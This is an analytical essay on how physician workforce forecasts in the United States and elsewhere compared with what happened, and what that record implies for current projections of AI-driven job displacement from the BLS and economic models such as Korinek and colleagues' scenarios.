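# What decades of mistaken physician forecasts imply for projections of AI job displacement

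## How planners estimate how many doctors a country will need

Physician workforce forecasting estimates how many doctors a country will have in some future year and how many it will need. Governments, professional associations and researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and governments have used them to decide how many medical students to fund and how many foreign doctors to admit. Forecasts of how many doctors there would be were often close, but forecasts of how many would be needed were often wrong, and planners announced shortages and surpluses that failed to appear. Forecasters now attempt something similar when they estimate how many people an occupation will still employ once artificial intelligence (AI) does part of its work. Medical forecasts have a longer record, and their methods are simple enough to examine in detail.

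Planners look far ahead because doctors take so long to train. In the United States, a future doctor spends four years at university, three or four in medical school, and another three to seven in residency (supervised hospital training) and further specialist training, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) in *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing* (2023). The AAMC adds that a new medical school can take five to ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop before its first students graduate. Governments therefore need to act before patients have trouble finding a doctor. Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing projects doctor numbers to 2048 in its *Whole of Medical Workforce Supply and Demand Model* (2026). It projects 15 years ahead for professions such as physiotherapy, and says it looks further ahead for doctors because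 they take longer to train.

### Supply, demand, need and requirement

Debate about doctor numbers is often muddled because people use the same words for different things, as Garrison, Neumann and Schoenman (1987) observed in *Assessing Physician Specialty Imbalances*, a paper for a US federal advisory council. Supply here means the number of doctors in practice, counted either as people or as full-time equivalents. The US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which produces the official American projections, treats 40 hours of professional work a week as one full-time equivalent. Most American doctors work longer than that, so the supply in HRSA (2025) is larger than the number of individual doctors.

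Demand means the services that people or their insurers will pay for at given prices. Need means the services that people ought to receive by some medical standard, whether or not anyone pays for them. Demand can fall short of need when poor patients cannot buy the care they need, or exceed it when well-insured patients consume care that is medically inappropriate.

Planners can base the requirement, the number of doctors a forecast calls for, on demand, need or a blend of the two. The forecast shows a surplus if supply exceeds the requirement and a shortage if supply falls below it. Medical Forum reported in *The doctor workforce imbalance in numbers* that Australia's projection for 2048 has a supply of 225,751 full-time equivalents and a requirement of 227,490, a shortage of 1,739, or less than 1 per cent. The overall shortage is small because a surplus of about 11,000 junior doctors mostly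 offsets a shortage of about 13,000 specialists (including general practitioners).

Planners project a shortage when they expect the supply of doctors to fall below the number required. Economists use the word to mean that buyers want more of something at the going price than sellers offer, and they treat high pay relative to other professions as a sign of a lasting shortage. Garrison and colleagues preferred to call the gap between supply and requirement an "imbalance", to keep the two ideas apart. The two can lead to opposite conclusions, as in the 1980s, when the two main federal forecasting efforts in the United States projected a surplus of doctors while some analysts took doctors' fairly steady real incomes as evidence that there was none. Incomes are an imperfect guide too, since insurance and public subsidy affect what doctors earn.

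### The supply equation

Forecasting supply is a kind of bookkeeping, which planners call a stock-and-flow calculation and repeat for each year up to the target:

*next year's stock = this year's stock + new graduates + immigrants − retirements − deaths − other exits*

Suppose a country has 100,000 doctors. In one year, 4,000 finish their training and start work, and 1,000 arrive from abroad. Another 2,000 retire, 300 die and 700 leave for other careers or other countries. The number of doctors the next year is 100,000 + 5,000 − 3,000, or 102,000. The attrition rate is 3 per cent, meaning that 3 per cent of doctors leave the workforce each year. If that rate stays the same and 5,000 doctors join each year, the country will have 103,940 doctors after two years and about 117,500 after ten. Roughly 74,000 of them were already practising at the start, and many of the others were already students,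 which is much of the reason supply can be forecast at all.

Small errors in the rates add up. With attrition of 2 per cent instead of 3, the same country has about 127,400 doctors after ten years. *Physician supply forecast* (Roberfroid, Leonard and Stordeur, 2009), a review of planning methods in richer countries, mentions an Australian projection from 2001 that was already 3.5 per cent too low by 2003 because the modellers had overestimated retirements. Immigration can change even faster. Belgian planners allowed for 100 foreign doctors a year, based on past experience, but after the European Union's enlargement in 2004 the number of visas for foreign doctors rose from 138 in 2005 to 430 in 2007.

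Even counting new graduates takes some care. In the United States, 51,130 doctors completed a residency or fellowship in 2022–23, but many were specialising further and would finish more than one programme. After removing the double counting, HRSA put the number who newly entered practice at 34,201. For retirements, it relies on a 2022 survey of 5,917 doctors that asked at what age they expected to retire. This work is laborious, but planners can count these quantities or ask doctors about them.

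### Four ways to estimate the requirement

The requirement is harder to estimate because it depends on care that doctors have not yet given. Planners estimate the amount of care that doctors will or should give in the target year, then divide it by the amount that one doctor gives. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then a research office of the US Congress, described this calculation in *Forecasts of Physician Supply and Requirements* (1980) and noted that forecasters generally hold output per doctor constant. Forecasters therefore disagree mostly about the amount of care. Roberfroid and colleagues found four approaches in use.

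The simplest method is to hold the ratio of doctors to population constant. If a country has two doctors per 1,000 people today, planners assume it will need two per 1,000 in 2040. *Methods and Tools Used to Estimate the Shortages of Medical Staff*, a review of European studies, found that ratios of this general kind were the most common method. Planners who hold the ratio constant assume that the present number, mix and distribution of doctors are adequate, and that doctors of a given age and sex will keep doing the same amount of work.

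Planners who work from demand start with the care that people of each age and sex now use, and apply those rates to the future population. They assume that present use is appropriate and that present staffing meets it, so they treat supply and demand as balanced in the base year. Some also extend past trends in use, which can change the result greatly. In the late 1970s the federal Bureau of Health Manpower calculated that population growth and ageing alone would raise demand from 378,000 doctors in 1975 to 415,000 in 1990. It then added a trend of rising use per person, based on the years 1968 to 1976, and reached 600,000. OTA pointed out that visits to doctors' offices showed a downward trend when measured from 1971. Projected supply for 1990 was also 600,000, so adding the trend turned a projected surplus of 185,000 doctors into a balance.

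A need-based estimate uses medical judgement about how much care people should receive, instead of observed use. Australian planners, for instance, expected one radiation oncologist to treat 250 new patients a year, so they estimated how many newly diagnosed cancer patients should have radiotherapy and divided by 250. The Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC), which reported to the US government in 1980, did this on a much larger scale, specialty by specialty. The method assumes that a health system can and should meet every need, and that care goes to people in proportion to their need. An obvious weakness, as Garrison and colleagues pointed out, is that training the number of doctors patients need does not guarantee that anyone will employ them.

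The last approach is benchmarking. Planners look for a region or health plan that has few doctors and no measured harm to its patients, then apply its staffing levels to the rest of the country. American forecasters in the 1980s and 1990s often chose health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that provide or tightly manage their members' care for a fixed payment. Planners who use this approach assume that the benchmark population is comparable to the rest of the country, or that they can adjust for differences in age, health, insurance and the organisation of care.

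A hypothetical example shows how much the estimates can differ. A region has one million people, 2,000 doctors and 5 million visits a year, or 2,500 visits per doctor. The 800,000 residents under 65 make four visits each, and the 200,000 older residents make nine. In ten years the region will have 820,000 younger and 280,000 older residents, and its planners project a supply of 2,300 doctors.

| Method | Calculation | Doctors required | Result against a supply of 2,300 |
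|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio | 1.1 million people × 2 per 1,000 | 2,200 | Surplus of 100 |
| Demand | (820,000 × 4 + 280,000 × 9) ÷ 2,500 | 2,320 | Shortage of 20 |
| Need, if a medical panel recommends 5 visits for younger and 10 for older people | (820,000 × 5 + 280,000 × 10) ÷ 2,500 | 2,760 | Shortage of 460 |
| Benchmark, if a neighbouring region manages with 1.7 doctors per 1,000 | 1.1 million people × 1.7 per 1,000 | 1,870 | Surplus of 430 |

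Nobody has made a mistake in the arithmetic, and all four planners agree about the future population and the future supply.

Real estimates also vary with the method used. *A Comparison of 3 Methods for Estimating the Requirements for Medical Specialists* (Anderson et al., 1997) estimated how many ear, nose and throat surgeons the United States required. One estimate came from a panel of these surgeons, who judged need by GMENAC's procedure, another from the federal model of demand, and a third from staffing in three large HMOs. For 1994, the need-based method gave 6,611 surgeons and the demand-based method gave 8,860. The country had 7,006 in practice, which was 395 too many by the first estimate and 1,854 too few by the second. Because 1994 was already over when the study appeared, uncertainty about the future explains none of this gap. Within any one method, changing one or more key assumptions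 could also turn a shortage into a surplus, or the reverse.

No one method consistently gives the highest estimate. The need-based estimate was lower than the demand-based one for the American surgeons, but it was the highest of three projections of how many eye specialists Ontario would require in 2005. It projected 585 full-time equivalents, compared with 559 from a model based on use and 489 from a ratio that experts had recommended.

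Newer techniques refine these calculations. A microsimulation, such as HRSA's current model, simulates individual doctors and patients who together represent the population. Each doctor has some probability of retiring or moving in a given year, and the program works through those events one person at a time. System dynamics models add feedback and delay, so a change in one part of the system can alter another some years later. *Exploring Unintended Consequences of Physician Supply-oriented Policies* describes one that researchers built for the AAMC, in which 14,000 additional residency places increase the supply of doctors, but a continuing fall in working hours largely offsets the gain.

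Such detail helps most where data are good, mainly on the supply side. HRSA's main demand projection still applies present patterns of care to the future population. In *HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025), a chapter of its technical documentation, the agency acknowledges that extrapolating from the past may miss changes in how care works, including AI.

### Projections and predictions

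When criticized for wrong numbers, forecasters typically reply that they made a projection, not a prediction. A projection is the number that follows if certain rates hold, whereas a prediction is a claim about what will happen. The AAMC makes this distinction, and doubts that anyone can accurately predict the supply of doctors or the need for them, because both depend on politics, technology, the economy and many individual decisions.

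HRSA is similarly careful. Its main scenario, the "status quo", assumes that numbers of graduates, working patterns and use of care continue as they are now. The agency also publishes variants, such as 10 per cent more or fewer graduates, or retirement two years earlier or later, but warns in its *Health Workforce Projections Dashboard* that these are not scenarios "likely to occur". The status quo scenario also gives good reason for doubt, because HRSA's model has no mechanism by which a shortage raises wages. The agency acknowledges that a real shortage presumably would raise them, which would attract workers and lead employers to use labour more sparingly.

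The condition is easily lost when projections are reported to the public. When the Australian projections appeared, the medical news site AusDoc ran the headline *Australia will need 7000 extra specialists in seven years*. The words "if current trends continue" came further down. The way projections are presented also contributes, because a single figure for a single year looks like a fact about that year. OTA made this complaint about federal planners' projection of 600,000 doctors for 1990. The number seemed fixed, but it depended on full federal funding for medical schools, which OTA thought unlikely, and on the expected effect of a 1976 law restricting the immigration of foreign doctors.

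The purpose of projections also encourages readers to treat them as predictions. HRSA hopes that its projections will serve as early signals, so that students and governments can act before an imbalance becomes severe. But nobody would spend ten years and several hundred million dollars on a medical school because of a number they considered merely hypothetical. Anyone who acts on a projection has judged its assumptions likely enough to justify acting, and to that extent has treated it as a prediction. "It was only a projection" is therefore a weak defence when the number turns out to be wrong, because somebody chose the assumptions even if the arithmetic was sound.

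## What physician forecasts predicted and what happened

### From shortage to surplus

The first American forecasts were of a doctor shortage. A presidential commission recommended federal money for medical education in 1952, and advisory committees did so again in 1958 and 1959. Congress did not act until 1963, when it voted funds to build and enlarge medical schools. In the mid-1960s the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare announced that the country was 50,000 doctors short. Congress and the public accepted the figure almost immediately, according to *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy* (Ginzberg, Brann and colleagues, 1981). At a 1966 conference in Florida, the economists Eli Ginzberg and Rashi Fein were the only participants willing to question the need for more doctors, and a professor of medicine said he was appalled to hear an economist doubt it.

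The number of medical schools then grew from 89 in 1965 to 127 in 1982, and the number of first-year students rose from about 9,000 in 1966 to more than 17,000 (Ahern, Tarlov and Sloan, *Medical Education and Societal Needs*, 1983). Foreign-trained doctors made up nearly a third of the additions to supply between 1966 and 1976. In 1974 the assistant secretary for health suggested to Congress that the shortage was over and that a surplus might follow, and in 1976 Congress declared in law that the shortage no longer existed. Nobody can now check the shortage forecasts of that period, because the country went on to train more doctors.

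GMENAC, the committee that estimated need specialty by specialty, reported in 1980 that the United States would have 536,000 doctors in 1990 and require 466,000, a surplus of 70,000. For 2000 it projected a supply of 643,000 and a surplus of 145,000. It recommended that medical schools cut enrolment by 10 per cent and that the government restrict the entry of foreign-trained doctors. Two years later the federal Bureau of Health Professions, which projected demand rather than need, forecast a surplus of only 21,000 for 1990. The bureau's supply figure was 10 per cent higher than GMENAC's, mainly because it counted each resident as a full doctor, while GMENAC counted each as 0.35. Its estimate of the doctors required was 22 per cent higher, because it expected each patient to keep using more care. Alvin Tarlov, who had chaired GMENAC, and his co-authors wrote in 1983 that total supply could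 be projected with reasonable accuracy but that requirements were "much more problematic".

More surplus forecasts followed, and *The Physician Workforce of the United States* (Green, Dodoo and colleagues, 2004) reviews them for the Robert Graham Center, part of the American Academy of Family Physicians. In 1988 HRSA projected that the surplus would reach 70,000 doctors by 2000. That year the American Medical Association (AMA) avoided the word "surplus", which it considered a value judgement, but expected the supply of doctors to grow by 23.8 per cent over ten years and the use of their services by only 14.5 per cent. In the 1990s the Council on Graduate Medical Education (COGME), a federal advisory body, warned of too many specialists and too few generalists, and wanted to limit new residents to 110 per cent of the number of American medical graduates. In 1994 Jonathan Weiner, a health services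 researcher, applied the staffing levels of HMOs to the whole country and forecast a surplus of 165,000 doctors by 2000. In 1996 a committee of the Institute of Medicine advised against opening new medical schools.

A few forecasters dissented. In 1995 Richard Cooper, a physician who studied the medical workforce, predicted only a modest surplus that would end after 2010. When he substituted newer population projections in other people's forecasts, the surpluses they had predicted shrank or vanished. In 2004 he wrote in *Weighing the Evidence for Expanding Physician Supply* that the surpluses had "never materialized".

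### Supply forecasts against the actual numbers

Green and colleagues compared three of these forecasts with the number of doctors the country had in 2000. Each forecaster had counted doctors differently, so Green's team recounted the 2000 workforce using each forecaster's definition. The errors in this table are percentages of the actual number.

| Forecast for 2000 | Who counts as a doctor | Projected | Actual | Error | Expected balance |
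|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMENAC, 1980 | All active doctors, with a resident as 0.35 | 643,000 | 674,000 | −4.6% | Surplus of 145,000 |
| AMA, 1988 | Doctors with an MD degree in patient care, with a resident as 1 | 633,000 | 654,000 | −3.2% | Supply growing faster than use |
| COGME, 1994 | All doctors in patient care, without residents | 550,000 | 574,000 | −4.2% | Too many specialists, too few generalists |

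(The study prints the percentages for GMENAC and the AMA the wrong way round. It also gives the AMA's projection elsewhere as 653,000, which would make it almost exact.)

GMENAC's forecast was therefore within 5 per cent of the actual number twenty years later. This was partly luck, because two of its errors partly cancelled out. It expected MD-granting schools to admit 18,151 new students a year, but they admitted only 17,254 in 1982. Meanwhile, about 4,500 foreign-trained doctors were arriving each year, more than the 4,100 it had allowed for.

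All three forecasts of supply were too low, which makes the missing surplus harder to explain. GMENAC's figures imply that the country would require 498,000 doctors in 2000. If that had been right, the actual supply of 674,000 would have produced a surplus of 176,000, larger than the one GMENAC forecast. The country ended up with more doctors than GMENAC expected, so schools and governments cannot have prevented the surplus by heeding the warning and holding supply down. Since the supply forecasts were close, the large error was in the forecasts of how many doctors the country would require.

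Supply forecasts in other countries were also fairly close. Roberfroid and colleagues compared projections from France, Australia and Ontario with later counts. Their published percentages use inconsistent signs and bases, so the errors below are again calculated from the raw counts as percentages of the actual number.

| Projection | Years ahead | Projected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
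| France, from 1982 | 6 | 180,691 | 164,667 | +9.7% |
| France, from 1985 | 9 | 193,160 | 184,156 | +4.9% |
| France, from 1988 | 9 | 197,406 | 189,802 | +4.0% |
| France, from 1992 | 2 | 185,260 | 184,516 | +0.4% |
| France, from 1992 | 7 | 192,779 | 196,968 | −2.1% |
| France, from 1992 | 12 | 195,714 | 211,425 | −7.4% |
| Australia, from 2001 | 2 | 54,294 | 56,207 | −3.4% |
| Australia, from 2001 | 3 | 55,000 | 59,004 | −6.8% |
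| Ontario, eye specialists | 10 | 418 | 387 | +8.0% |

Every error is below 10 per cent, although the Australian projection went wrong quickly. Roberfroid and colleagues concluded that errors grow with time, as they did in the French projection from 1992, but the largest French error came after only six years. A standard correction would not have helped French planners, because they overestimated supply in the 1980s and underestimated it in the 1990s. The Ontario forecast was 418, plus or minus 10, and the actual number fell well outside that range.

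The AAMC has similarly compared ten projections of full-time equivalent physician supply in the United States in 2020 with the estimated number for that year. The estimate fell within the projected range for half of them. The earlier projections were further off, some too high and one too low. Eight of the ten were the AAMC's own, and it published two of those in 2020 and 2021, when there was little or nothing left to predict. But a projection counted as a failure even if the estimate fell just outside its range, so the result is not necessarily worse than the Graham Center's.

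### Whether the surpluses were real

People who say that a surplus of doctors did not appear have inferred it from indirect signs, because no census counts how many doctors a country needs. Roberfroid and colleagues reproduce a list of these signs drawn up by Australian planners. Signs of a surplus include a workforce growing much faster than the population, falling numbers of patients per doctor, falling incomes, and too little work for doctors to maintain their skills. Signs of a shortage include unfilled posts, unacceptably long waiting times and overworked doctors.

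The United States did show the first sign of a surplus. The number of doctors in patient care rose by 78 per cent between 1981 and 2001, and during the 1990s supply grew twice as fast as the population. Other signs appeared around 1980, when HMOs, hospitals and public clinics told Ginzberg and colleagues that recruiting had become easier. There was also a rumour that an employer in San Francisco could hire a doctor more easily than a nurse, and for only a little more money. But Ahern and colleagues reported that the average doctor's patient visits fell only from 132.6 a week in 1981 to 130.9 in 1982, despite a recession and a growing number of doctors.

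Cooper accepted that doctors were abundant in the 1990s, but considered this temporary. COGME had warned of too many specialists, but its *Physician Workforce Policy Guidelines for the United States, 2000-2020* (2005) cited reports of shortages in radiology, anaesthesiology, cardiology and several other specialties. A surplus of 145,000 would have been more than a fifth of all doctors in 2000, and it would have been hard to miss that many doctors without work or sharing too few patients.

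None of these signs is conclusive. Regulation, fixed budgets or a dominant employer can hold pay down during a shortage, and a strong union can raise pay without one. Waiting times may lengthen because a hospital is badly run, and planners have no agreed limit for how long a wait should be. A post may go unfilled because there are too few doctors, or only because the employer offers too little.

Weiner, the family doctor Kevin Grumbach and the economist Uwe Reinhardt argue that a health system can absorb more doctors than it needs. Doctors with time to spare can ask patients to return more often, order more tests and operate on milder cases, and insurers will pay for much of it. Ginzberg and colleagues raised this possibility in 1981, though they also thought more specialists might lower costs. On this view, full employment among doctors does not refute a forecast of a surplus. Better data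 on pay and vacancies would not settle whether this objection is right.

Some evidence supports the objection. Weiner found that a broad range of staffing levels could meet patients' demand. Green and colleagues summarize a 2002 study that found 58 generalists per 100,000 people in Houston and 98 in Philadelphia. Places with many generalists, such as Miami with 92, had no better mortality, patient satisfaction or quality of care. *U.S. Physician Workforce*, a commentary in the same journal issue as Cooper's article, warned that too many doctors would create strong pressure to overuse care. It added that if doctors generate demand for their own services, each extra doctor raises costs for a career of about thirty years. Cooper's article, however, argued that doctors' ability to create demand had a small and inconsistent effect on total spending, and that the necessary care patients went without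 exceeded the unnecessary care they received.

By GMENAC's standard, the surplus it predicted did arrive. Its estimates imply that one doctor could serve about 523 people. At that ratio, the United States would have needed about 561,000 doctors in 2004, but it had 780,000, or one for every 376 people. It also had more than twice as many cardiologists as GMENAC's standard called for. Yet that year Cooper named cardiologists among the specialists in shortest supply. The two claims are compatible because GMENAC estimated the need for doctors, while Cooper estimated the demand for them.

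The forecast surpluses therefore did not show up as unemployment or idleness among doctors. It is still disputed whether the country had more doctors than its patients needed, and employment figures cannot settle that question. But the surplus forecasts were wrong when judged by employment, which is the relevant measure for forecasts of AI displacement because displacement means a fall in the number of people working in an occupation.

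Sometimes there is more direct evidence that a forecast of requirements was too low. *Pitfalls encountered while projecting the future Israeli anesthesiologist workforce* (Wimpfheimer, Ginosar and colleagues, 2026) revisits projections that the same research group made from a 2005 survey, when 30 Israeli hospital departments employed 711 anaesthesiologists. One projection, labelled needs-based, kept the ratio of anaesthesiologists to population constant and implied that the country would require 195 to 269 more by 2021. The other used the expected number of operations and implied 267 to 281 more. By 2021 the same departments employed 1,227, an increase of 516. The projected increases were 38 to 54 per cent of the actual increase, and the implied totals were 19 to 26 per cent too low.

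Israel's population grew faster than the forecasters expected, which explains part of the error. But even with the true population, the ratio method gave only 261 to 281 additional anaesthesiologists, about half the actual increase. The population had also aged, births had increased, and anaesthesiologists were doing more work outside operating theatres, for instance during catheter procedures on the heart. A 2011 union contract gave each of them two more weeks of holiday a year, which nobody had foreseen in 2005.

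Hospitals hired at least 235 more anaesthesiologists than either method had called for, and still wanted more. In 2021, 21 of 34 department heads said their hospitals routinely closed operating rooms or cancelled procedures for lack of anaesthesiologists. Department heads have an interest in reporting shortages, but cancelled operations are stronger evidence than general complaints about staffing. The forecast was too low, at least relative to demand.

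### Cooper's shortage forecast

In 2004 Cooper forecast that by 2020 or 2025 the United States would be short of as many as 200,000 doctors, or 20 per cent of the workforce it would need. He based this mainly on the past relationship between economic growth and the use of doctors. COGME, which commissioned a study to test his approach, abandoned its concern about surpluses and projected a shortage of about 85,000 in 2020. It estimated that supply could be between 972,000 and 1.08 million full-time equivalents and demand between 1.03 and 1.24 million, so the outcome could be anything from a surplus of 50,000 to a shortage of nearly 270,000.

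Cooper's percentages imply that the country would need about a million doctors and have about 800,000. HRSA's National Center for Health Workforce Analysis counted 990,869 active doctors in 2023, plus 159,425 residents (*State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025*, 2025). The comparison is rough because Cooper adjusted his supply for doctors' shorter working hours and for the work of other clinicians, while the federal figure is a head count. Even so, the country already had almost as many active doctors as his forecast implied it would need, even without residents.

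This reverses the usual pattern. If about a million doctors found work, Cooper's estimate of how many would be needed was reasonable or even low, and supply grew faster than he expected. Enrolment in MD-granting medical schools had been steady at about 66,000 when he wrote, and by 2020–21 it was 94,068. The number of other clinicians grew too. There were about 115,000 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients) in 2004, and American employers had 307,390 on their payrolls in 2024. Cooper had called for more doctors, so it would be unfair to treat the growth in their number simply as his mistake. But because supply grew, even an accurate demand forecast doesn't show that the shortage he predicted occurred.

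HRSA's estimates for the years around Cooper's target date are lower than the shortage of 200,000 doctors he forecast. *The Physician Shortage*, a commercial white paper, quotes HRSA's November 2023 projections as putting the 2025 shortage at 57,259. A year later HRSA projected a shortage of 124,180 for 2027. Like Cooper's forecast, these numbers rest on an estimate of how many doctors the country needs, which nobody has observed. The evidence for local shortages is more direct. In December 2025 about 92 million Americans lived in places that the government had designated as short of primary care. Those shortages are serious, but they do not establish a national deficit of 200,000, since doctors may be in the wrong places or the wrong specialties. Cooper's shortage has to meet the same standard of proof as the earlier surpluses. On the available evidence, he was right that demand would grow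 and probably wrong about the size of the gap.

### The latest projections

Both of the main American forecasters still project shortages, though their numbers differ greatly. In 2017 the AAMC projected a shortage of between 40,800 and 104,900 doctors by 2030, as the American Hospital Association reported in *AAMC updates physician shortage projections* (2017). Two years later the range was 46,900 to 121,900 by 2032, according to the American Hospital Association. In 2021 the AAMC put the upper figure at 124,000 by 2034. Its most recent report, from March 2024, projects a shortage of between 13,500 and 86,000 by 2036 under the scenarios the AAMC considers most likely.

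The estimate fell partly because the AAMC now assumed that the number of residency places would grow. AAMC president David Skorton warned that this would not happen without additional funding, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Why new estimates project a smaller physician shortage*. The lower estimate therefore depends on a policy that the AAMC was still asking the government to adopt.

HRSA's projections have moved even more. In November 2023 it projected a shortage of 81,180 full-time equivalent physicians by 2035. A year later, *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected a shortage of 187,130 by 2037, the gap between a demand for 1,136,490 doctors and a supply of 949,360. HRSA's December 2025 projection is 141,160 by 2038. The projected shortage more than doubled in one year and fell by about a quarter in the next, while the target date moved by three years. The newest figure is also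 well above the top of the AAMC's range for 2036. In 2004, Green and colleagues had advised family doctors to "avoid over-reacting to the workforce study of the day".

The national total also hides large differences between areas and specialties. *The physician shortage by specialty*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that HRSA projects enough doctors in 2038 to meet 95 per cent of demand in metropolitan areas but only 42 per cent elsewhere. Today's Hospitalist reports that the same projections show enough vascular surgeons to meet only 66 per cent of demand, but enough emergency doctors to meet 116 per cent.

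The AAMC Research and Action Institute has pointed out that HRSA projected a primary care shortage of 68,020 doctors by 2036 alongside surpluses of 74,770 nurse practitioners and 13,190 physician associates. Nurse practitioners and physician associates also diagnose and treat patients, and their combined surplus is larger than the doctor shortage. HRSA acknowledges that they could take over some of the doctors' work, but its headline shortage counts only doctors.

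## What current forecasts say AI will do to jobs

Forecasters now have to estimate how much of nearly everyone's work AI can take over, just as nurse practitioners can take over some of a doctor's. Their forecasts range from a slight effect on the economy to the loss of half of all junior office jobs. The forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

### Five claims about AI and work

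Imagine a company that employs 100 people to answer customers' questions. A forecaster could make any of these claims about it:

1. AI can answer the questions.
2. The company uses AI to answer them.
3. The work takes fewer hours of human labour.
4. The company employs fewer people.
5. Those people are worse off.

Any of these can be true without the one below it. The company may distrust AI that works well, or adopt it and find that staff spend the time they save checking its answers. If the work does take fewer hours, cheaper service may bring in more customers. If the company does cut jobs, its former staff may find better ones.

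Yong Suk Lee (2026), in *Position*, lists cost, data, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance among the factors that decide whether a firm uses AI that already works. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reports that people so far use AI for only a fraction of what it could do.

A forecast of what AI will be able to do can easily become a forecast of job losses. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company would probably have AI that year that could write code like a mid-level engineer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) took this to mean that mid-level coders would be unnecessary soon, perhaps within the year, though it also reported that Zuckerberg expected the need for human coders to shrink only eventually.

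Even a correct employment forecast doesn't establish how people will fare. Trammell and Korinek (2023) found in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that wages could rise or fall if machines did all the work of production. The number of jobs lost is also a poor guide to hardship. Klein suggests in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* that losing 8 million jobs might be harder to handle than losing 80 million, because governments rescue people in a general catastrophe but tend to neglect smaller groups.

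### Counts of exposed jobs

An exposure score is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five such measures in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three are ratings of what AI could do in theory, and two are based on records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The BLS sorted 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. TechInformed counted 206 occupations in the very high group, including web developers and customer service representatives.

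That is a quarter of all occupations, but it does not mean that a quarter of jobs are at risk. The BLS ranks occupations against each other, so some would rank highest however weak or strong AI was. It warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or AI adoption, or estimates of how many workers AI will replace. The categories are also out of date in one respect, because the three theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

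Measures of exposure do not agree well either. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared a slightly different set of five. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that Slok found the most disagreement about the jobs people most often call endangered, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

Researchers can test whether AI does the tasks that a score attributes to it. But a score includes no date or number of jobs, so it can't be checked against employment figures. A score supports the first of the five claims, or the second if it measures use, but people often cite it as evidence for the fourth.

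### Models of the whole economy

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published an influential estimate of how much AI would add to productivity. He relied on Hulten's theorem (1978), which holds that when a task becomes cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly the cost saving multiplied by the task's share of total spending. Acemoglu assumed that within ten years AI would profitably affect a little under 5 per cent of the economy's tasks, by value, and cut their cost by about 15 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or the 0.07 per cent a year that the economist Anton Korinek quoted in a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

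The calculation gives the same result whether AI helps workers or replaces them, as long as the cost saving is the same, so it is not a forecast of employment.

A newer model keeps the sum and adds a labour market. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wrote it for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In their middle scenario, AI affects 30 per cent of the tasks people do by the start of 2030. People use it on 40 per cent of the occasions when those tasks come up, and it cuts the cost each time by about 36 per cent, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale the model uses. Labour accounts for 0.6 of national income, so the gain in productivity is

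*0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032*

or about 3 per cent. That is more than four times Acemoglu's figure for a whole decade, and the difference comes from the inputs.

To get from productivity to jobs, Korinek and colleagues add assumptions about how much AI use replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks for people appear for each task AI takes over. They also assume how readily investors supply more capital and how hard it is for an office worker to move to another kind of job. Unemployment in the model comes mainly from the difficulty of that move. Jobs are available elsewhere, such as in nursing or construction, but people take time to find them.

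The projected job losses depend heavily on how many new tasks appear. Suppose AI does 12 per cent of the economy's tasks, as in the middle scenario, and replaces workers in three-fifths of those. By the model's approximate formula, employment in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) eventually falls by about 5 per cent if no new tasks appear, about 3 per cent if one appears for every two that AI takes over, and less than 1 per cent if one appears for each.

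The published results for 2030 cover a wide range. Some of the figures below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and from Anthropic's summary for general readers, *What will our economic future look like?*

| Scenario | Tasks AI does | GDP, compared with no AI | Unemployment | Cognitive employment | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
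| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 0.1 points higher than without AI | Little change | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% | Down about 4% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32.4% | Nearly 12% | Down more than 20% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues place the modest scenario slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one close to forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs, such as accounting, is 11.5 per cent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in other jobs, such as electrical work, is 34 per cent higher.

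Some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Their shrinking is largely an assumption of the model. When AI makes a task cheaper, customers buy more of it, but in the model's main setting the increase is always too small to make up for the labour saved. Published estimates of the increase range from too small to make up for it to more than enough.

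Korinek and colleagues say that their scenarios are "not predictions" and assign them no probabilities, so nothing that happens by 2030 can refute them. The model behind the scenarios is easier to test. In 2030, someone could enter the actual AI use and cost savings and check whether the model produces the actual unemployment rate. Because the scenarios hardly diverge before the end of 2027, today's figures are little help in choosing between them.

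### Official projections

The BLS also projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) projects 176.2 million American jobs in 2035, 5.9 million (3.5 per cent) more than in 2025. The BLS expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4 per cent, or 752,100, and gives AI as one of the reasons. It expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 per cent, partly because businesses will want more AI systems.

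*Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the BLS assumes in its projections that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past. Its staff depart from the historical pattern for an occupation only when they find convincing evidence of a change. The BLS considers the assumption of steady progress generally sound because employers take time to work out how to use new technology, but it accepts that AI may speed up progress.

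This caution keeps the projections stable from year to year, even as AI develops. The previous year's BLS projections, for 2024 to 2034, had office and administrative jobs falling by 3.9 per cent and sales jobs by 2.0 per cent. The new projections have them falling by 4.0 and 1.4 per cent.

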